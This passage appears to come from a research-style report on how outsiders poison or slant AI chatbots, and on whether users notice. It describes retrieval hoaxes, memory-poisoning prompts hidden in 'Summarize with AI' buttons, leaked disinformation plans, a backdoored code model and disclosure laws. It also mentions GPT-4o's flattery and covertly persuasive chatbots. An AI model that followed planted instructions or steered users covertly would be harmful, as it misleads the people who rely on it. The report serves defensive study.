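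When Schneier introduced the story, he claimed that anyone can poison AI training data by creating a website. That explanation is very unlikely because the chatbots picked up the page so quickly, and pretraining can take months. They almost certainly found the page through a search. Germain's later edit to the page also suggests this. Some answers had mentioned that the ranking might be a joke, so he added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the ranking more seriously. Editing a web page cannot change the weights of a model already in service, but it changes what the model reads the next time a search finds the page.

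The answers could change back just as fast. Less than four hours after Schneier's post went up, an anonymous commenter reported putting the question to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to the comment, Grok described the page as a deliberate fake and mentioned the coverage on Schneier's blog. If the comment is accurate, Grok was using text that was only hours old. By then a search would have found articles about the hoax as well as the hoax itself.

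Germain had also chosen a nearly perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's figures show almost no searches for the subject, so a single page could easily dominate it. His question assumed that such a ranking existed. The test therefore shows that one person can decide a chatbot's answer on a subject nobody else has written about, but it is weak evidence about subjects with good sources. In the invented case of medicines A and B, a fake leaflet would work this easily only if the search found no genuine warning about the pair.

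The hoax could still affect a later model through its training data. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, so it may have collected Germain's page, probably along with many articles explaining that he made it up. Someone could test this by asking the model about the ranking with web search off, but a correct answer might only mean that the corrections outnumbered the hoax.

### Instructions behind a "Summarize with AI" button

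Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, says that other people use such tricks too. In the same month as Schneier's post, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to influence what chatbots remember about their users.

Some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's chatbot with a request already filled in. It contains instructions to summarize the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the chatbot stores that added instruction, it may treat it as the user's own preference in later conversations.

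According to Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), the researchers came across the buttons while studying prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They then reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminal groups. Several requests promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company. The most aggressive tried to store whole passages of advertising copy.

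These figures are for attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many chatbots stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says that success varied between chatbots and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its most alarming example is an invented story about a finance director who spends millions on a cloud supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft did demonstrate, using a fictional website, that a planted instruction can appear in a chatbot's list of memories.

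There were probably more than 50 attempts, since a count based on email would miss buttons whose links nobody had emailed. Many of the websites also have comments or forums, and Microsoft warns that a chatbot told to trust such a site might also trust what strangers write there.

The technique, which Microsoft calls memory poisoning, does not change the model. A planted memory affects one user until that user deletes it, which most chatbots allow. The technique is hard for outsiders to detect because an auditor using a new account has no planted memories, and could find nothing wrong while other people were getting slanted recommendations from the same product.

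### Tools for promoting products in answers

Microsoft traced the buttons to ready-made tools, including free code and website plugins, so the companies did not have to work out the method themselves. The tools' makers promise to "build presence in AI memory" and present the method as a form of search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of making a page appear higher in search results.

Much of that business is legitimate. A manufacturer that describes its product clearly and accurately helps chatbots answer questions about it. The hidden instructions are different because a user who asks for a summary unknowingly tells the chatbot to favour a company from then on. Paid articles and press releases fall between the two because they may be accurate but can give a chatbot many copies of one company's view.

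In DFRLab's test, Llama completed the text of a paid press release, which suggests that paid text may reach training data too. But the model could have learned the text from another copy, and reciting a press release does not show that the model would give a slanted answer to an ordinary question.

### The leaked plan for a German encyclopedia

The Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company. The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the SDA for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. According to one document, dated 15 January 2026, a project aimed at Germany had already created 200,000 web pages.

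The German news site T-Online had reported on the same leak in May. Its article, which Watson republished as *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, explains that the project is a German-language clone of Wikipedia. The agency wanted chatbots to draw on its disinformation when people asked questions in German.

The two reports give different targets, though both cite a planning document with the same date:

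| | Baker and Bengani | T-Online |
|---|---|---|
| Pages created so far | 200,000 | Over 200,000 |
| Articles to adapt for search engines each month | 100 | 200 |
| Goal for chatbots | "Train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles | Feed about 500 hand-edited articles a month into AI platforms |

Most of the 200,000 pages presumably repeat Wikipedia rather than propaganda, since a clone starts as a copy. At 500 edited articles a month, the agency would need about 33 years to edit them all. A few hundred altered articles could still do harm if they covered the right subjects, and the accurate pages around them might make the site look trustworthy.

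It is also unclear what the agency meant by training a platform, since only the developer decides what goes into the training data. The agency may have meant getting its pages into search results, or having its staff paste articles into chatbot conversations, which would normally affect only those conversations.

The files are probably genuine. Most have no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the content and style matched earlier documents, some of which the US Justice Department released in 2024. Baker and Bengani used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian internet address. Germany's domestic intelligence agency knows of the leak but has not said whether it is authentic.

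Even if the files are genuine, the agency's claims in them may not be accurate. Its documents are full of performance targets, and staff discussed funding and approvals in the leaked chats, so it had a reason to exaggerate its progress. Neither news report contains a test in which a chatbot repeated something from the German pages. Such a test would be hard to run because the planning document does not name the websites.

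There is more concrete evidence of a similar plan in Armenia. A proposal dated 14 April 2026 described a Wikipedia clone that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. Baker and Bengani found three sites, registered in January, with pages about Armenia copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. One page appears to be the article on the Armenian diaspora with its references to the end of the Soviet Union removed. The sites' internet provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election. The sites show that someone had built clones like the one in the proposal, but not that any chatbot had used them.

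A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely succeed for long because they lack the editors to stay up to date. This matters less if the pages are meant for crawlers, which save outdated pages as readily as current ones. But publishing many pages for crawlers does not guarantee that a model will repeat them. In DFRLab's test, Llama did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another SDA operation.

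OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the plan as a success. Its AI-generated summary states that the agency created thousands of fake websites and that the campaign is "directly influencing AI outputs". Nothing in the Bloomberg investigation supports the second claim. Researchers who count incidents from such databases need to check the original reports to avoid counting plans as successful attacks.

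### Protesters who publish bad data

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI models. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. Its organisers are anonymous. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes one who works for a large US technology company, and Futurism reports this person's claim that the members work for major US AI companies.

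Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor inspired the organisers. But a backdoor that needs a trigger does not make a model worse in general, so protesters who want to make a commercial model visibly less reliable would probably need far more text. An essay from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews as *In the face of rampant AI*, repeats the misunderstanding by saying that 250 documents could compromise models of any size.

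Most of Poison Fountain's faulty code passed the filters in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, so some of the campaign's material could get into training data. Reporting on the campaign has so far provided no evidence that this material has made a commercial model perform worse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing movement but gives no example of a model the movement has damaged. The article also notes that AI companies filter and review their data.

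TechRadar sees a greater risk in specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. If that is right, the protest could do the most harm to organisations it was not aimed at. Supporters can reply that sabotage has a long history in labour disputes. The essay from The Conversation mentions hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls, though this affected the guests.

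The essay also describes the law as unclear. The EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures against data poisoning, while individuals who poison data might break US or UK computer misuse laws and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. The Australian Federal Police has also created such a tool with Monash University, which lets people alter their own photographs so that others cannot use them to make deepfakes.

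### Microsoft's Tay

People often cite Tay as the first chatbot that its users poisoned. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Some of its worst posts were sentences that users had told it to repeat, which required no learning. Tay also gave offensive replies without such a command. It may have learned these from users, because Microsoft had designed it to learn from conversations.

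Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but it did not give enough detail to show whether Tay had learned from users' messages or only repeated them. The incident does show that a group of users can quickly ruin a chatbot that reuses what they say. It is a poor guide to current chatbots, where the nearest equivalent is submitting manipulated ratings of their answers, which would affect only a later version.

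### How strong the proof is

Tay may have learned from its attackers, but none of the incidents involving current chatbots is a confirmed case of outsiders changing the answers through training. The table groups the incidents by entry route and includes the Pravda network for comparison.

| Entry route | Incident | Proof that answers changed | Did the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | BBC hot-dog test | Strong: several chatbots repeated an invented ranking within a day | Almost certainly not |
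| Retrieval | Pravda network | Moderate: audits found citations and some false answers, often without a clear cause | Not shown |
| Stored memory | "Summarize with AI" buttons | Weak: 31 companies tried, but Microsoft did not measure changes in answers | No |
| Users' messages | Tay | Strong: its posts were public | Possibly |
| Search or training | SDA's German encyclopedia | None: planning documents only | Not shown |
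| Training data | Poison Fountain | None: some of its code passed rebuilt filters | Not shown |

The incidents in the table were easy to discover. Germain published his own hoax, the protesters advertise for supporters, and someone leaked the SDA's files. Microsoft could search for the hidden instructions because the links contained them in full. A successful attack on training data might leave no such evidence. The attacker would have good reason to keep quiet, the false answer would come without a link, and the page that caused it might have disappeared years earlier.

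A simple calculation shows how little the absence of known cases may mean. Suppose that 50 attacks on training data had succeeded, and that each independently had a 1% chance of coming to light:

chance that nobody has discovered any of them = 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

If each attack had a 20% chance of being discovered, the chance that all 50 went undiscovered would be about 0.001%, and the lack of known cases would be strong evidence that there had not been 50 successful attacks. The number of attacks and the chances of discovery are invented. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but it is probably low for a false claim without a trigger, because most methods for inspecting finished models were not designed to find such claims.

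## Experiments on whether users notice slanted answers

Most methods for inspecting models miss biases that have no trigger, so the last check is the person reading the answer. To test how well readers catch these biases, researchers secretly slant a chatbot, let people use it, and then ask what they noticed and what they now believe.

In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 81 college students and a system that searches a collection of documents before it answers. The questions were about Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. One group used a clean system, and a second used one whose collection contained planted documents. Both groups rated each man on a seven-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support, before and after four rounds of questions. A third group used the manipulated system but instead judged whether the answers looked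 normal or deliberately manipulated.

Opinions in the first group stayed largely stable. In the second, 52% of the students moved in the attacker's direction. The average shift was 23% of the scale for Biden and 24% for James, or about 1.4 points out of seven if it covers everyone in the group. The third group's judgements were as follows:

| | Biden | James |
|---|---|---|
| Identified what the manipulation was about | 22% | 7% |
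| Suspected manipulation of something else | 52% | 41% |
| Noticed nothing | 26% | 52% |

Gong and colleagues count the middle row as a failure, so they report that over 85% of users missed the manipulation. But about three-quarters of the students suspected something in the answers about Biden, and almost half did in those about James. Those shares are hard to interpret because the students were looking for manipulation, and nobody asked the clean group the same question, though some people would probably suspect a clean system too. The groups were also small. If each had 27 students, the 22% is six people, and the true share could be from about 9% to 42%.

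The manipulation came through retrieved documents, but the same answers from a poisoned model would presumably change as many minds and be just as hard to spot, because readers react to the text they see. Such answers would be harder to check, because a poisoned model has no planted document for a suspicious user to open. The slant may not be as strong, though, because the model reads a planted document whenever the search finds it, whereas a bias learned in training may appear in only a few answers.

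### Political advice

Most other experiments slant the chatbot with a hidden instruction. Fisher, Feng and colleagues did this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo. Each participant did two tasks in random order. In one, they used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

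Participants from both parties moved towards the chatbot's side. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education funding by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety funding by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative change of opinion, compared with the neutral version. The liberal version had no extra effect on those topics, apparently because the neutral version had already moved participants from both parties to the left.

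When the researchers asked afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets had shifted about as much as everyone else's. Fisher and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and people who notice bias may also differ from others in other ways. One plausible reason noticing might not help is that the slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different subjects, such as safety and veterans in the conservative version. A reader who senses that kind of slant has no false statement to reject and can't easily work out what the answer left out.

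In one of the comparisons, the slanted answers swayed people less if they said they knew more about AI than most. This is only a correlation, and Fisher and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test.

### Writing assistants

In an earlier experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote alone, and others used a tool that suggested how to finish their sentences. The tool ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and was set up to argue for one side.

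In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Researchers often express such a difference in standard deviations:

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The effects here were small by the usual conventions, with d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own view, compared with 30% when they didn't. An attacker who reinforces what people already think is therefore less likely to be caught, though this also leaves fewer people whose views could be changed.

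Jakesch and colleagues first tried to fine-tune the model to express the opinion, but the fine-tuned versions did not do so consistently. They used hidden instructions instead, and 86% of the full sentences the assistant then suggested supported the intended side. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a strong, consistent slant produced by instructions rather than training.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) also reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes moved towards the assistant's position and most participants were unaware of its bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people had partly written the slanted text themselves.

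### Hidden advertising

Product promotion resembles the brand preferences that researchers have planted in models. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the books, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time. Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

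| Version | Chose a promoted book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

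Putting promoted books first had little effect, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large one. The five models did not differ significantly. The models praised the promoted books, but the best predictor of success was how they treated the other books, which they described flatly or with caveats. A user who sees only one conversation cannot tell that the chatbot would have praised a different book in another.

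The detection score combines whether people noticed any steering with how well they identified the promoted books. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% noticed something, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were promoted:

22.3% × 80.1% ≈ 17.9%

By the same calculation, about 10% of people reported steering by the chatbot that only put promoted books first and described them neutrally. Because that version wasn't designed to influence people, this is the closest these experiments come to a false-alarm rate. The figure was only slightly higher, at 14.6%, for the chatbot designed to influence people covertly.

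People can also notice a promotion without recognising it as one. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot with advertisements inserted into its answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions".

### A coding assistant that really was poisoned

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that did use a poisoned model. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 6.1 billion parameters to suggest insecure code when a request contained certain ordinary programming terms. They then gave three tasks to 30 professional developers without telling them about the poisoning. Ten used the model to write code from a description, ten used it to complete code as they typed, and ten had no assistant.

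Developers who asked the assistant for code from a description accepted the poisoned suggestions in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. On a task that involved looking up internet addresses, 70% of them wrote insecure code, compared with 20% of the developers without an assistant. On a database task, 90% of both groups wrote insecure code, so the poisoned suggestions did not raise the rate. Security experts did no better overall than the other developers. Most developers checked only whether the code worked, and the poisoned code passed that check.

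The developers who used a code-completion tool accepted poisoned suggestions only 30% to 40% of the time. Most had started by searching the web, so they often knew what they wanted to write before the tool suggested anything. This suggests that chatbot users could protect themselves by reading an independent source before asking, but the evidence is thin because each group had only ten people.

Oh and colleagues' experiment had no group with an unpoisoned assistant. This is a serious gap, because some of the harm they found may come from relying on any assistant. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an ordinary assistant also wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

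### Warnings, labels and explanations

A remedy that helps people notice a slant may not stop the slant from changing their beliefs. A remedy could also make people distrust correct answers.

Digital Watch reports that in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants' attitudes still shifted when the researchers gave them a general warning about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote.

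Specific labels did more to help people notice the promotion than to change what they chose. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning combined with labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the share who chose a promoted book fell by only 5.7 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, though the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points, so labels may have some effect. The researchers tested the warning and the labels only together, and recruited the group that saw them a few weeks after the group that didn't. The detection score for this version may be too low, because people who saw a "Sponsored" label might not have described the promotion as bias.

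Labels have a more basic limit as a defence against poisoning, because someone has to know which answers to label. A company knows which products it is paid to promote, but a developer whose model has learned a false claim about medicines A and B does not know the claim is there. Until someone finds it, the developer can only give a general warning.

Once a developer has found a slanted answer, it could tell the people who received it. Salvi and colleagues tested something similar by revealing which books they had promoted and letting participants choose again between their book and a $1 bonus. Roughly a third had first kept the book. After the reveal, that share fell by about five percentage points among participants who had seen the persuasive versions, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. Participants could not switch to a different book, so the test doesn't show how many would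 have done so. It also doesn't show whether a correction would undo a false belief, because no choice of book was wrong.

Another possible remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce reliance on wrong advice and can even increase trust in that advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse after a biased answer from a chatbot, and showing them its reasoning did not help. The doctors also tended to rate those answers neutrally or badly, so some may have sensed a problem without being able to correct it. The study's statistical uncertainty is too large to give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

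None of these experiments compared slanted answers with and without source links. A link would let the patient in the medicine example open the fake leaflet, but it might also make the answer look better supported. A chatbot built on a poisoned model might cite a reputable page for a claim that came from its weights rather than from that page. Researchers could test the effect of links by giving people the same false answer with no link, a link that supports it or a link that contradicts it, then recording who opens the page and what they believe afterwards.

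The experiments with warnings and labels also did not measure trust in correct answers, although that could decide whether a general warning does more good than harm. One suitable measure is

discernment = share of correct answers believed − share of slanted answers believed

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 answers are slanted and users believe 90% of both slanted and accurate answers. If a warning lowers both rates to 80%, users form 2 fewer false beliefs but also 98 fewer true ones, and discernment stays at zero because they still believe both kinds of answer equally often. Losing true beliefs does harm where AI advice is useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice left them worse off than no advice.

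### High stakes and repeated use

The closest evidence offers little reassurance that people read more carefully when more than a free book depends on the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Expertise helped, but the radiologists could also check the suggestion against the image, and a patient who asks about medicines A and B usually has nothing comparable. The experiment used simulated suggestions instead of a chatbot, so it is an imperfect guide to both patients and clinics.

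Most of the chatbot experiments lasted a single session and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Over months, people might learn to distrust a slanted chatbot or come to rely on it more. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes somewhat closer to testing repeated use. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased algorithm's answer each time. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the cases where the algorithm disagreed, and their judgements became more biased. But this was one experiment with a simple visual task. No experiment described here followed people who used a poisoned chatbot for months, or gave patients slanted answers about their own treatment.

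### Persuasive power and poisoning

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Such results matter for how much harm a slanted chatbot could do, but not for whether an outsider can slant it through its training data. A rough formula keeps the two apart:

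people misled = people who ask × chance that the answer is slanted × chance that a slanted answer persuades

Persuasion experiments measure how often slanted answers persuade readers, usually with a system that the researchers control, while poisoning experiments measure how often a poisoned model gives slanted answers. The number of people misled depends on both rates. If 100,000 people ask about a subject, 2% of the answers are slanted and a fifth of those persuade the reader, the model misleads 400 people. A model twice as persuasive would mislead 800, but it would mislead nobody if later training removed the bias.

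The two factors may also be linked, because a model with a planted preference does not necessarily argue for it. In the book experiment, the same chatbots had little influence when they only listed promoted books first, but a great deal when they were instructed to persuade. A poisoned model that names one brand slightly more often may be closer to the first case.

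## What users are told and what they could be told

People often fail to notice a slanted answer, so they depend on the developer to tell them. Five laws set out what developers of large models must disclose: the EU's AI Act, two laws in California, and one each in New York and Illinois. Under these laws, the public learns roughly what a model trained on, and regulators learn about certain serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to contact people who received a false answer. Consumer protection or liability law might require it in some places, depending on the harm.

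### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). They must do so by the first interaction, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a software-readable form, though the law firm Sidley describes a provisional agreement that treats systems already on the market differently. Neither duty covers the source or accuracy of an answer, so a patient who asks about medicines A and B learns only that a machine wrote the reply.

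Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, asks for the kinds of source, the dates of collection and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. AIAL found no provider that had named these domains. Even a complete list would be of limited use against poisoning, because it might show that a developer had collected text from a large health forum, but not which posts, and it would leave out most small sites. The Commission can now act on missing information, because enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Massa, Grech and Scicluna, 2026).

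Regulators and business customers are entitled to more detail than the public. The Commission's AI Office can request technical documentation, which must cover where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. Developers must also give companies that build products on a model up-to-date information about its capabilities and limitations. If a developer treated a planted claim as a limitation, a pharmacy with a chatbot built on the model might learn of it before any patient did.

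Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
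- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition does not depend on the cause, so poisoning counts if it leads to one of these outcomes. Otherwise, the provider does not have to report it under this article, even if many people have read the false claim.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, sets more precise deadlines. A company that has signed its safety chapter has 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, after learning that its model was involved. These reports go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. The code also asks companies to assess the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation. That might cover a covert political slant, but probably not a false claim about two obscure medicines.

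Article 15 of the Act names data poisoning and requires protection against it in high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The essay from The Conversation was therefore too broad in saying that the Act requires developers in general to take such measures. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The rules for high-risk systems will also apply later than planned, because the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, as the law firm COBALT (2026) explains.

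### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites before releasing a generative AI system or substantially changing one. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, whether the developer bought the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). None of the items concerns poisoning.

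One item comes close, requiring developers to state whether they cleaned or modified the datasets and what they meant to achieve. A developer who removed poisoned pages and retrained the model would probably have to update this entry, but could describe the purpose as improving accuracy without mentioning an attack.

Grok's developer, xAI, is trying to overturn AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the US constitution by exposing trade secrets and forcing the company to speak, as Sokhansanj explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expects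 the appeals court's opinion later in 2026. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues against xAI in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), saying that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

Sokhansanj calls AB 2013 "modest on its face". If the courts decide that even the high-level summary it requires reveals too much, a law that required a list of websites or the results of poisoning tests would be unlikely to survive a legal challenge.

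The other three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then had it rewritten to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled on the other two. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so they leave out many smaller chatbots.

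Developers covered by these laws must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and within 72 hours in the other two states. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

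Poisoning would rarely count as such an incident. One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, in which a single event must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed certain crimes without human oversight, or escaped control. A false statement about two medicines meets none of these conditions. The laws also exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, as the forum posts in the medicine example would be.

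A developer must also report unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition does not settle whether this covers planted training text. A lawyer could argue that an attacker who plants text modifies the weights without permission, but the developer deliberately modified them by training on text it chose to collect. Treating the modification as the developer's own seems more natural when the attacker only posted on a forum than when a contractor deliberately corrupted example answers.

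People who received false answers would learn very little from incident reports, which are exempt from public records laws in California and New York. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of SB 315, contains a similar exemption. New York's RAISE Act, as written in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), provides only for anonymised yearly summaries from 2028. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, with a public summary. Those audits will check whether a developer follows its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, so auditors would not have to look for slanted answers.

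| Duty | Who gets the information | Deadline | In force from | Does it cover poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50: notice that the system is AI | Users | First interaction | 2 August 2026 | No |
| AI Act, Article 53: summary of training content | The public | Release of the model | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No |
| AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Only if it leads to serious harm |
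| AB 2013: description of training data | The public | Before release | 1 January 2026 | No |
| SB 53: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Probably not |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| SB 315: critical safety incidents | Illinois' emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Probably not |

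The state laws may not last in their current form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### What developers have announced in the past

Two incidents in 2025 show what companies told users when a chatbot's behaviour changed. Neither was data poisoning.

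On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI announced that someone had changed the chatbot's pre-prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the topic or the person. It promised to publish Grok's pre-prompts, add checks on who could change them and set up round-the-clock monitoring. It did not list the affected replies, though most were public and users had already collected many of them.

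On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a short explanation the next day. In a longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI gave the dates and said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It also admitted that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off before release, and that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

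In both cases users learned within days what had happened and roughly why, and OpenAI's second post was unusually frank. Disclosure was easier in these cases because the odd behaviour was easy to see, and the companies could trace it to a recent change of their own and quickly reverse it. When a model learns a false claim from the web, there may be no recent change to examine and no quick way to restore a clean model. Neither company contacted people individually about the answers they had received. That mattered less than it would have after bad medical advice, although some users may have acted on OpenAI's flattering answers.

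Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. All three states accept a system card as a transparency report, but none requires it to include tests for poisoning. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes accidental contamination. An early version of the model sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios about a deceptive AI because its pretraining data included transcripts that Anthropic's own researchers had published. Anthropic found this before release and trained the model further to correct it. The example shows that a company can disclose such a problem in a few paragraphs without giving attackers much help, though not whether the company would have found a false claim about two medicines.

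### What developers could say before anyone uses the model

Developers could publish more useful information about training data without listing every page. For example, they could state what share of the text came from pages where strangers can post, whether they removed users' comments, and whether they recorded where each document came from.

Telling users that a company tests for poisoning would be of little value without the subjects tested, the number of questions and the smallest problem the test could detect. For example, a developer could choose 400 pairs of medicines that are dangerous together and, with web search off, ask 59 different questions about each pair, or 23,600 in total. For each pair, that would probably be enough to catch an error that appears in 5% of answers. The developer could also tell users which medicines it left out.

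Most users would never read this. Researchers, journalists and companies that build on the model would, and they could check the claims or ask about the gaps.

### What could come with each answer

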